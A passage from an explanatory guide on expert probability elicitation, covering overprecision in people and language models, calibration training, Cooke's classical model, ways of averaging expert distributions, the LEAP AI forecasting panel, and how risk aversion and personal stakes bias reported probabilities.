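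When asked, many of them said they had little confidence in their choice of category. Those who were "not at all confident" gave probabilities about 14 points lower than the first group's, while those who were "extremely confident" gave probabilities about 15 points higher. The higher probabilities can't be right, because even someone who is certain of the category should only match the first group. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add one to the other.

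This explanation suits the engineer's case well, since she has a class of similar jobs to think about. It applies less easily to a question like the year of Mozart's birth, where there is no spread of cases. The worst hit rates are also hard to explain this way alone. For the engineer's 90% ranges to be right only half the time, her uncertainty about the average would have to be more than twice as large as the variation among the jobs themselves. The participants were members of the public, and Soll and colleagues leave open whether specialists used to assessing risk make the same mistake.

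The explanation suggests a remedy, although these experiments did not test it. The client could ask the engineer how much jobs vary and, separately, how far off her estimate of the average might be, then combine the two answers himself.

### What feedback and training achieve

Alpert and Raiffa also tried to correct their students. After the first ten questions they showed them the results, explained them and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (fractile is another word for quantile). The students then answered ten more. Schaefer and Borcherding trained 22 students over four sessions, and Pickhardt and Wallace trained two groups over five and six. The hit rates before and after were:

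| Training | 50% ranges | 98% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, two groups | 33% to 44% | 61% to 77% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, another group | 36% to 43% | 79% to 91% |
| Schaefer and Borcherding | 23% to 38% | 61% to 88% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, five sessions | 39% to 49% | 68% to 80% |
| Pickhardt and Wallace, six sessions | 30% to 45% | 54% to 76% |

Every group improved with training, but the true value still fell outside their 98% ranges 4 to 12 times as often as it should have. The trainees may have learned only to widen all their ranges, which would capture the true value more often even if they couldn't tell which quantities they knew less about.

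Practice without calibration feedback seems to help less. In a simulated factory, 32 graduate students made forecasts over 17 "days" and did not improve. Their forecasts missed 7% of the time one day ahead and 32% three days ahead. An expert predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year and saw every result, but any improvement came in the first few days. Seeing results was evidently not enough for this expert, though it may be why some weather forecasters, who see theirs daily, do so well.

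Some well-meant advice makes ranges even narrower. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to check that the range between their quartiles held half of the probability. Most of the students who changed their answers made the range narrower, and the group's 50% ranges contained the true value only 25% of the time. The bets described earlier for checking quartiles could have the same effect, because they make an expert's answers match her beliefs without correcting those beliefs.

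Feedback also needs a lot of data. Lichtenstein and Phillips simulated someone who says 20% for events that happen 35% of the time and 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. After 100 questions, this person could have as much as a one in two chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. An engineer who finishes six jobs a year would therefore need to answer calibration questions in addition to getting feedback from those jobs, but training on easy questions may not carry over to hard ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that trainees may need practice on both.

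### Language models as experts

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues tested them in October 2025 on questions from the Science Olympiad, a US school competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (about $10^{13}$ pennies). The models' 99% ranges, which contained the truth about 65% of the time as mentioned earlier, did barely better than their 90% ranges. For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the researchers also built ranges from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer, without asking it to state a range:

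| Confidence requested | Hit rate of stated ranges | Hit rate of ranges built from the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The model's probabilities therefore reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that each time a model answers, it uses only part of the distribution it has inferred and treats that part as the whole. This resembles the small-sample theory for people, and it would explain why the hit rate stops rising as the requested confidence increases. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the models tested were small and cheap.

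Qin and Andriushchenko reported in April 2026 that when 11 larger models answered news questions with a search tool, every model's 90% ranges contained the true answer well under 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest hit rate at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. Most models exceeded 80% when the true answer was between 1 and 10 but fell below 65% when it was above 100,000. More reasoning helped some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, which rose from 65% to 73% between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, but GPT-5.1 did not improve.

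Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so the figures may understate how well models released since then perform. The problem may still exist, however, and a client can check by giving a current model a set of calibration questions.

Accurate estimates can come with ranges that often miss the truth. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave copies of a model different professional backgrounds and had them act as a panel of five experts. The panels estimated how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, using the results of other agents as evidence. Panels of GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 missed the true rates by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, yet the panelists' "plausibility ranges" contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. These figures show that a client could not treat the ranges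 as limits, but they don't prove overprecision, because Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as having a stated probability.

People and models have mostly answered different questions, so the hit rates above can't show which of them is more overprecise. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, planned a direct comparison in which both give probability distributions. The plan counts a distribution as overprecise if it is narrower than the true one. That test would not count the marathon judge as overprecise, because her distribution was wider than the true one, even though it was much too narrow for what she knew.

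## Correcting and combining experts by their past accuracy

A client who knows that an engineer's past ranges were too narrow can widen her next one. Suppose she stated 90% confidence in each of her last 40 ranges, but only 28 (70%) contained the true duration. For a new job she gives 9, 14 and 25 weeks as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Going by her record, the job has a 70% chance of taking between 9 and 25 weeks, not the 90% she states.

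To widen the interval to 90% with the normal-curve rule described earlier, the client multiplies both distances from her median by 1.59, which gives 6.1 to 31.5 weeks. If he thinks durations vary in proportion to their size, he can multiply the distances between the logarithms by 1.59 instead, which gives 6.9 to 35.1 weeks.

He can also calculate the multiplier from her record without assuming any curve. For each past job, he divides the distance between her median and the outcome by the distance between her median and the end of her range on that side. A job that finished exactly at the end of its range scores 1, and one that finished 50% farther from the median scores 1.5. He sorts the 40 scores and uses the 37th smallest as his multiplier. If the new job is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the ranking, so there is a 37 in 41 chance (90%) that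 the widened range will contain the outcome. This method, called conformal prediction, needs at least nine past jobs for a 90% range, and with exactly nine the client has to use the largest score.

A short record makes any such correction very rough. If 7 of 10 ranges hit, the engineer's long-run hit rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%, and the normal-curve multiplier from 3.6 to 0.9. Even with 28 hits out of 40, the multiplier could be between 1.2 and 2.3. The client can make the estimate more stable by also using other people's records. If other engineers' 90% ranges hit 65% of the time, he might count that as 20 extra ranges with 13 hits. An engineer with 9 hits out of 10 would then have 22 out of 30, or 73%, and he would still widen her ranges by about half. He has to judge how many extra ranges to count.

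He should also check whether the jobs that missed her ranges finished early or late. If 11 of the 12 finished late, the engineer is probably too optimistic, and he should shift her ranges later before he considers widening them.

### When the correction goes wrong

An expert's record may come from easier questions than the new one. An engineer who has estimated 40 house extensions may be much further off on her first tunnel, and a multiplier of 1.59 would then be too small. It would be too large if the old jobs were harder. General-knowledge quizzes are an even worse guide. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found in 1988 that experts' performance on such questions did not predict their performance in their own field.

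The engineer may also respond to the correction. If she has seen her record and already widened her ranges to a true 90%, the client's multiplier turns them into 99% ranges. If she wants him to use the ranges she believes in, she can cancel the correction by dividing their widths by 1.59 before she answers. Scoring the corrected ranges would reward her for this, because her expected score is best when they match her beliefs. The client should therefore score the ranges as she states them. He should also either show her the record and let her adjust, or adjust the ranges himself. Before doing both, he should check whether her hit rate has changed.

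### Cooke's classical model

A client who consults several experts can use their records to decide how much weight to give each one. The best-known method is the classical model, which Roger Cooke set out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains it in detail.

The analyst first chooses calibration questions, ideally on the same subject as the real questions and with answers that will arrive soon, such as figures in an official report due next month. Past facts from a related subject are a last resort. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. They also recommend that the calibration questions take exactly the same form as the real ones, because skill at one form of question may not transfer to another. In a couple of studies, the experts who were better at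 giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how the quantities were related.

Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every question. These divide the possible values into four parts, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The analyst counts how many answers actually fell in each part. Suppose two engineers answer ten calibration questions:

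| | Below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| First engineer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Second engineer | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.06 |

To get the calibration score, the analyst first measures how far the observed shares $s_i$ are from the expected shares $p_i$ over $M$ questions:

$$2M\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

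This is 0.9 for the first engineer and 7.3 for the second. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance. The analyst reads it from a standard curve (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). It is a p-value, so a low score is evidence of poor calibration. With ten questions nobody can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall below the 5% quantile.

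The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For the new job, the first engineer gives 9, 14 and 25 weeks and the second gives 18, 22 and 29. The analyst takes the span from the lowest value to the highest, 9 to 29 weeks, and extends it by 10% at each end, to 7 and 31. If $r_i$ is the share of this span that lies in an expert's part $i$, then

$$\text{information} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

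The score is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole span. Here it is 0.23 for the first engineer and 0.51 for the second. The score depends on more than the width of the 90% range. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, on a scale from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 scores about the same as one with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

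An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, if the calibration score reaches a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.05, which both engineers reach. The products are 0.192 and 0.032, so the first engineer gets 86% of the weight and the second 14%, although the second is twice as informative. This version uses each expert's information score for the question at hand. Another version uses the average over the calibration questions, so the weights are the same for every question.

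The analyst then averages the two distributions with these weights. The model spreads probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles, so the first engineer's distribution gives a 25% chance of exceeding 20 weeks, compared with 17.5% in her more detailed table. The second engineer's gives 72.5%. The weighted average is 32%, while equal weights would give 49%, so the choice of weights matters a good deal to a client worried about a penalty clause at 20 weeks.

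It also depends on very little evidence. If one more of the second engineer's ten answers had fallen below her 5% quantile, her calibration score would have been 0.014, under the cut-off. Her weight would then have been zero, and the combined chance would have dropped from 32% to 25%.

Small coincidences can also affect the scores of good experts. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who give identical 90% ranges for ten questions, but one also gets four medians exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it, so this expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated and warn against reading much into the difference. But other things being equal, weights proportional to the score would give the more accurate expert less than half the weight of the other.

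Analysts often choose the cut-off by trying each expert's calibration score in turn and keeping the one that gives the combined distribution the best score. This can leave only one or two experts with any weight. The other experts still affect the result because their answers help set the span. In a study of ice sheets, removing an expert with no weight lowered the combination's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3.

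### Do the weights beat a plain average?

The case for testing experts is strong. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Asking experts to rate one another doesn't seem to be a good substitute, because in the few studies that tried it, the group's rankings were negatively correlated with performance.

Combining experts' estimates helps under almost any weighting. Hanea and Nane scored 222 combined distributions from 74 studies, a third of them equally weighted, and only 6.7% had a calibration score below 0.05. In the 63 studies with at least ten calibration questions, weighting experts by performance gave clearly better calibration than equal weighting in 32 and clearly worse in 5, with no clear difference in the other 26. The performance-weighted distributions were also more informative in the vast majority of studies.

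However, these comparisons used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the calibration questions and scores the result on the others. Colson and Cooke published such tests in 2017, and according to Hanea and Nane they confirmed the advantage of performance weights. Performance weights lose some calibration on questions they were not fitted to, but they still do better than equal weights on calibration and information combined. Their lead grows as more questions are used to set the weights.

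Researchers now suggest using about 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights. With ten questions, that leaves two for the test, and two answers give almost no information about calibration. Averaging over many splits of the questions and many studies helps, but the splits within a study reuse the same few answers. The tests also cover only the calibration questions, because the true answers to the questions clients pay for are rarely known in time.

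Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe criticised performance weighting in two articles in 2015, stating in the title of the second that "only experimental evidence" will determine whether it is useful. Almost all the existing evidence comes from studies by the method's practitioners, who did not randomly assign experts or questions to different methods. Hanea and Nane reply that Cooke's model meets four principles for a rational consensus, including empirical testing and equal treatment of experts beforehand, and that critics have not named a further principle it violates. This defends the procedure's fairness but doesn't show that its forecasts are better. Hanea and Nane also accept that nobody has shown that the differences in scores would have changed actual decisions.

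Equal weights often do as well as performance weights when only a central estimate is needed. For a full distribution, the evidence favours performance weights if the analyst has 15 or more good calibration questions. With only a handful of questions, equal weights are safer, because performance weighting can exclude an expert over a single answer.

### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

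Whatever the weights, the analyst has to decide what to average. Cooke's model averages probabilities. For each duration, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities that the job will be done by then. The alternative is to take each probability and average the durations that the experts attach to it. Anyone who averages the experts' low values and then their high values in a spreadsheet is averaging quantiles, perhaps without realising that there was a choice. With two experts and equal weights, the formulas are

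$$F(x) = \frac{F_1(x) + F_2(x)}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q(u) = \frac{Q_1(u) + Q_2(u)}{2}$$

where $F$ gives the cumulative probability of a duration and $Q$ gives the duration for a cumulative probability. The results can be completely different. Suppose one engineer is 90% sure that a job will take 10 to 14 weeks, another is 90% sure that it will take 26 to 30, and both distributions are normal:

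| | 5% quantile (weeks) | 95% quantile (weeks) | Standard deviation (weeks) | Chance of 18 to 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | 10 | 14 | 1.2 | Almost 0% |
| Second engineer | 26 | 30 | 1.2 | Almost 0% |
| Quantiles averaged | 18 | 22 | 1.2 | 90% |
| Probabilities averaged | 10.4 | 29.6 | 8.1 | Almost 0% |

Both methods give a mean of 20 weeks. But averaging the quantiles makes the client 90% sure of an outcome that both engineers consider practically impossible. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two humps, one around 12 weeks and one around 28, with nothing between them. The total variance of this distribution includes the disagreement between the experts, which averaging the quantiles discards.

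Averaging quantiles is defensible when the experts are estimating the same thing from similar information and their differences are mostly noise. Errors in opposite directions then cancel, and the combined range need not be wider than the individual ones. But the two engineers can't be in that situation. If each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2 weeks, their estimates would typically differ by a week or two. They differ by 16 weeks, so at least one of them is wrong about something important.

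Averaging probabilities suits experts who disagree because they make different assumptions. If one engineer assumes there is rock under the site, the other assumes there isn't, and the client can't tell who is right, the client should plan for either. When the experts mostly agree, averaging their quantiles instead gives a similar result. For example, if their 90% ranges are 11 to 15 and 13 to 17 weeks, averaging quantiles gives 12 to 16 weeks and averaging probabilities gives 11.4 to 16.6.

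Averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated experts generally gives a distribution that is not well calibrated and tends to be too wide. Since most experts' ranges are too narrow, the extra width usually helps. Gaba and colleagues had 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage give 90% ranges for financial quantities. Even with 20 analysts in a group, averaging the ends of their ranges still gave ranges that were too narrow, while averaging their probabilities removed much of the overprecision. In 18 of 33 studies that used Cooke's model after 2006, the distribution from averaged quantiles had a calibration score below 0.05. Averaging probabilities is therefore the better default, particularly when the experts' estimates are far apart.

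### Agreement by discussion

Neither kind of average shows why the engineers disagree. If they talk, they may discover that only one of them has seen the ground survey, and the 16-week gap may disappear. Of these approaches, only facilitated discussion, as in the SHELF session described earlier, can correct this kind of mistake.

But a discussion can also remove a disagreement that should remain. A senior or stubborn engineer may win the others over without having better evidence. No one can reconstruct afterwards exactly how the group reached its final numbers, whereas anyone can recalculate a weighted average. A sensible compromise is to let the experts discuss the question and share evidence, then have them answer again in private and combine those answers by a rule fixed in advance. After the discussion, their errors will no longer be independent, which further weakens the case for averaging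 quantiles.

### How much AI experts disagree

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how much experts can disagree in a field with little settled evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the panel about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, which 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations answered at least in part. Panellists typically give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles for an uncertain quantity. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the probabilities.

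Across all the LEAP questions where experts could express uncertainty, 49% of the total variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. In the European inflation survey described earlier, forecasters' own uncertainty made up 73%. The balance in LEAP also depends on how far ahead experts are forecasting. For the share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, disagreement made up 35% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in forecasts for 2030.

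The method of combining the answers also affects the result here. For the 2030 question, the median expert's 25% and 75% quantiles were 9% and 28% of work hours. Averaging the experts' probabilities instead gave quantiles of 7.3% and 34.6%. The first pair leaves out much of the disagreement among the experts.

The even split between doubt within experts and disagreement between them is approximate. The variance depends heavily on the tails, and the experts gave no values beyond their quartiles, so Murphy and colleagues had to extrapolate. Overprecision would also distort the split. If the standard deviation of each expert's distribution should be 50% larger, doubt within experts would make up 68% of the total variance.

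Some outcomes are now known, and the experts' median forecasts of AI capabilities were mostly too low. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that AI would score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the median forecast for 2030, soon after the survey closed.

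The same thing nearly happened during a single survey in spring 2026. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

These results show more about the experts' medians than about their ranges. A range between the 25% and 75% quantiles should miss half the time, so a miss on one benchmark proves little, even if hundreds of experts share it. Many of the panel's questions also can't be scored until 2030 or 2040. Todd, a panel member, counts three of his own forecasts inside his intervals and two outside, although some of the three will not be final until the end of 2026. If he was giving quartiles, as the panel usually does, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect two or three hits out of five.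 However, his forecasts were too low in both misses.

An analyst correcting the panel's forecasts should therefore first consider shifting them towards faster progress, and only then consider widening them. Even shifting them could be a mistake if the experts have already learned from their errors. Todd says he had corrected the two main causes of his low forecasts by the end of 2025, so a correction based on his 2025 record could make his later forecasts too high.

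## How an expert's attitude to risk changes the answer

The corrections in the last section assume that an expert's numbers reflect her honest beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. But an engineer who says "28 weeks at worst" may be giving the figure she believes, the one that earns her the most, or one that nobody could blame her for later. If she gives a wide range, she may know little about the site, or she may just hate the true value falling outside her range.

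Risk aversion means preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. It can change the engineer's answer whenever her reward depends on how the job turns out, even though the client can learn nothing about the job from this preference. The effect is easiest to calculate when the reward is money.

### A yes-or-no event

Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that a job will meet its deadline. The client pays her by the quadratic scoring rule, which is the Brier score turned into money. If she reports a probability $q$, she receives, as a share of £100,

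$$S_1 = 1-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if the job is on time}, \qquad S_0 = 1-q^2 \ \text{ if it is late.}$$

If her real probability is $p$, raising $q$ slightly changes her average payment in proportion to

$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q.$$

Her average payment therefore rises until $q$ reaches $p$, and an expert who cares only about the average reports 80%.

A risk-averse expert also cares about how far apart the two payments are, because an extra pound matters more to her when she is getting less. Economists describe this with a utility function $u$, which gives the value she puts on each payment. Her best report then satisfies

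$$p(1-q)\,u'(S_1) = (1-p)\,q\,u'(S_0),$$

where $u'$ is the value of a little more money at that payment. With square-root utility, £100 is worth only twice as much to her as £25, and she would swap an even chance of £100 or nothing for a sure £25. The condition becomes

$$\frac{p(1-q)}{\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2}} = \frac{(1-p)\,q}{\sqrt{1-q^2}},$$

and for $p = 0.8$ the solution is $q = 0.737$. She does best to report about 74%:

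| Report | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Average payment | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £96.00 | £36.00 | £84.00 | 9.04 |
| 73.7% | £93.08 | £45.68 | £83.60 | 9.07 |
| 50% | £75.00 | £75.00 | £75.00 | 8.66 |

The expert gives up 40p on average by shading her report, but adds nearly £10 to the worse payment. She would report 83% when she believes 90%, and 10.5% when she believes 5%. A client who took the 10.5% literally would think the risk about twice as large as she does.

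Risk-averse experts report probabilities closer to 50% than their true beliefs. Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that this happens under every proper scoring rule that pays the same for a report of 50% whether or not the event occurs. The shift grows with the expert's risk aversion and is absent only when the expert's belief is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Depending on the expert's utility function, a smaller payment can reduce the distortion, increase it or leave it unchanged. With square-root utility, the engineer reports 74% whether the top payment is £1 or £1,000. These results treat the payment as if it were all the money she had. If she has £10,000 in savings and applies the square root to her total wealth, a scoring rule with a top payment of £100 lowers her report only from 80% to 79.95%.

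People do not seem to think this way, at least in experiments. Armantier and Treich asked 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso to bet on the roll of two ten-sided dice, so the true probabilities were known. The probabilities the students reported were biased towards one half. Multiplying the payments by ten, so that the largest slightly exceeded a graduate's monthly starting salary, increased the bias. Students who only imagined the large payments gave less biased but noisier answers.

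### A stake in the event

The engineer will usually gain or lose from the job itself, apart from what the client pays for her forecast. Suppose she has square-root utility, believes the job has an 80% chance of being on time, and gets a £100 bonus if it is. The bonus lowers her best report from 74% to 68%. A £1,000 bonus lowers it to 51%. A lower report insures her against missing the bonus, because the scoring rule then pays her more if the job is late.

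Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed in 1988 that a scoring rule elicits a risk-averse expert's true probability as the payments approach zero, but only if she has no other stake in the event (the "no-stakes condition"). Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted the paper as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. In Armantier and Treich's experiment, people reported lower probabilities for an outcome when they would receive a bonus if it occurred.

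The distortion is worse if the expert can also bet on the event. Suppose someone gives the engineer £1,000 and lets her bet any amount of it, at even odds, that the job will finish on time. With square-root utility, her best report is then 50% for any belief between 50% and 84%. She adjusts her bet to suit her belief and uses the scoring rule only to even out her income, so the client learns almost nothing from the report. A trader who forecasts a price and also trades on it is in a similar position.

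This kind of hedging makes an expert with a bonus sound pessimistic, but an engineer who also wants the client to approve the job has a reason to sound optimistic. The client can't correct for her stake until he knows which motive is stronger, so it is better to ask an engineer from another team.

### Why whole distributions suffer less

Risk aversion is less of a problem when the expert spreads probability over many possible values. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, find that plausible levels of risk aversion barely affect the important features of a reported distribution, provided that the expert maximises expected utility.

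The quadratic rule for a distribution works like this. The expert divides 100% among several bins. If $r_k$ is the share she gave to the bin that turns out to contain the truth, her score is

$$2r_k - \sum_i r_i^2.$$

To see why risk aversion matters less here, it helps to know her best report. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that for each bin it is her belief multiplied by the value of an extra pound if that bin wins, rescaled so that the bins add up to 100%:

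$$r_i = \frac{p_i\,u'(S_i)}{\sum_j p_j\,u'(S_j)}$$

If the payments $S_i$ were all equal, the multipliers would cancel and she would report her beliefs exactly. The distortion therefore depends on how much the payments differ. In the yes-or-no case they were £96 and £36. If the engineer honestly reports her original table under a rule scaled the same way, they run only from about £47 to £77, because no bin holds more than 40% of her probability. With square-root utility, her best report is close to the truth:

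| Weeks | Belief | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 10 to 14 | 40% | 37% |
| 14 to 18 | 25% | 25% |
| 18 to 22 | 15% | 16% |
| 22 to 28 | 10% | 11% |

Her median moves from 14 weeks to 14.4, and her 90% range from 9–25 weeks to 8.9–25.3. She believes there is a 17.5% chance of running past 20 weeks, when a penalty clause might start. If the client asks only about that event, she reports 24%, but the distribution she reports implies 19%.

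Her attitude to risk also has fairly little effect on the range she states. If the client pays her £80 minus £1 for each point of her interval score, and she has square-root utility, she will state a 90% range of 8.9 to 25.7 weeks when she is actually 91% sure that the true value lies within it.

These results depend on the expert being unsure. If she puts nearly all her probability on two bins, the yes-or-no case applies again. A reported number can also move past an equal share. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an example in which an expert believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 30%, 5% and 65%, and reports about 35% for the first, which is more than a third. They also prove that a client who takes such reports literally can approve a project when the expert's view of it is worse and reject it when her view is better.

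In *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) tested the theory on 126 students. The students briefly saw a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls, then spread 100 tokens over ten bins for the percentage that were red. One group could earn up to $50 directly. The other group could earn a higher chance of winning a prize, which should remove the effect of risk aversion. The two groups' average estimates differed by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

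The result is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the researchers compared only the groups' averages. Risk aversion should flatten a distribution, but flattening a symmetrical distribution doesn't change its average. Two groups could therefore have the same average even if one reported much flatter distributions.

### Measuring the distortion or paying differently

One remedy is to measure each expert's distortion and undo it. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009) do this in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* by first having people report on events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, under the same scoring rule. If the engineer reports 74% for a dice outcome whose true chance is 80%, the analyst reads her later 74% for a deadline as 80%. He doesn't need to know why she shades her reports, so the method works even for people who do not maximise expected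 utility.

The correction takes many extra questions, and it can't separate beliefs that lead to the same report. In the 2009 experiment, 15.3% of the 93 people's reports were exactly 50%, when only 5% should have been. If the engineer says 50% for every chance between 40% and 60%, no correction can show which one she meant. Armantier and Treich also found stronger distortion when probabilities were harder to work out, so a correction based on simple dice may be too small for a building job.

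Loss aversion can explain those extra reports of 50%, but square-root utility can't, since it predicts that answer only for a belief of 50%. Suppose the engineer treats the £75 that she could have for certain as her starting point, and feels the loss of a pound from there twice as strongly as the gain of a pound. Then she does best to report 50% for any belief between 33% and 67%, and 67% when she believes 80%. If the client halves every loss, this cancels the extra weight she gives to losses, and she does best to report what she believes. In an experiment with an adjustment of this kind, reports came close to the true probabilities, and fitting the adjustment to each person worked no better than using one for everybody. Using a single adjustment is much cheaper than measuring each expert separately.

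Another remedy is to pay in lottery tickets. The client fixes a single prize, say £100, and the expert's score sets her chance of winning it. If $P$ is that chance, her expected utility is

$$u(0) + P\,\bigl[u(100) - u(0)\bigr].$$

The part in brackets is fixed, so whatever her attitude to risk, she wants $P$ to be as large as possible. Under a proper scoring rule, she achieves that by reporting honestly. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, do this by drawing a random number and awarding the larger of two prizes if the expert's error is smaller than that number. The argument fails if she has a stake in the event, because the prize is then worth more to her in one outcome than in the other.

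On paper, lottery tickets are the best solution for an expert with no stake. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people respond to them as the theory says. They told students the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 8 in 10, and then asked for that chance. The right answer was simply the number the students had just read. All of them were told that honest answers would give them the best chance of winning $8, but only some saw the exact chances attached to each report:

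| What students saw | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the figures without the calculator also tended to err towards 50%, while the other two groups did not. A separate group saw their chances only as feedback after each round, and its share of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The students' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false reports.

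The chances of winning may explain this bias towards the centre. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and says so has a 96% chance of winning the prize if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If the student says 70% instead, the chances are 91% and 51%. That looks like a good trade, and it lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%. Some students wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, which reanalysed the same data, confirmed the bias.

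A client who pays in lottery tickets should therefore tell the expert that honest answers serve her best, and give the formula only if she asks for it. In the group that saw no figures, only one student in 60 asked for it. An engineer may be more curious, and may not believe the assurance without seeing the arithmetic. If so, a calculator like the one in the experiment would do less harm than a bare table of chances.

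The last remedy accepts that risk aversion will widen the expert's range and guarantees only a minimum. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, pay nothing if the truth falls outside the range. If it falls inside, a range of width $W$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ earns

$$\left(1 - \frac{W}{b-a}\right)^{(1-\gamma)/\gamma}$$

of the full payment. Any expert who is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and whose beliefs have a single peak, will state a range that she is at least $\gamma$ sure of. It will also contain the values she considers most likely. No rule can secure exactly $\gamma$ from everyone, because a sufficiently risk-averse expert will always widen her range to avoid getting nothing.

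The guarantee can be very loose. With $\gamma = 50\%$ and a scale from 0 to 40 weeks, the engineer does best to state 8 to 22 weeks, which she is 90% sure of, if she is risk-neutral or has square-root utility. If she is much more risk-averse, she states 8 to 28 weeks, which she is certain of. In either case, the client learns only that she is at least 50% sure. The rule helps the client find out when she expects the job to end, but it is a poor way to get a 90% range.

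For a single yes-or-no event, the loss-aversion adjustment seems the most practical of these remedies. For a duration or a cost, it is simplest to ask for a whole probability distribution without changing the payments.

### Experts whom nobody pays by score

Most experts never encounter a scoring rule. An unpaid expert with no interest in the event has no reason to distort her answer, but also no financial reason to think hard about it. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which proper incentives produced better answers than no incentives. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that elaborate incentives did not always give better data than simply asking. If the lack of payment mainly adds noise, as in Burkina Faso, the client can reduce that noise by averaging answers from more people,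 though this won't remove a bias they share.

Unpaid experts still have their reputation at stake. An engineer who expects blame for late jobs will add weeks to her estimate, even if she is not risk-averse. Suppose that each week of overrun hurts her reputation nine times as much as each week of padding. The arithmetic is the same as for the quantile score, and she does best to give her 90% quantile, 22 weeks. If she holds the same belief but is bidding for the contract, and a week added to her bid hurts her three times as much as a week of overrun, she does best to give her 25% quantile, 11.5 weeks.

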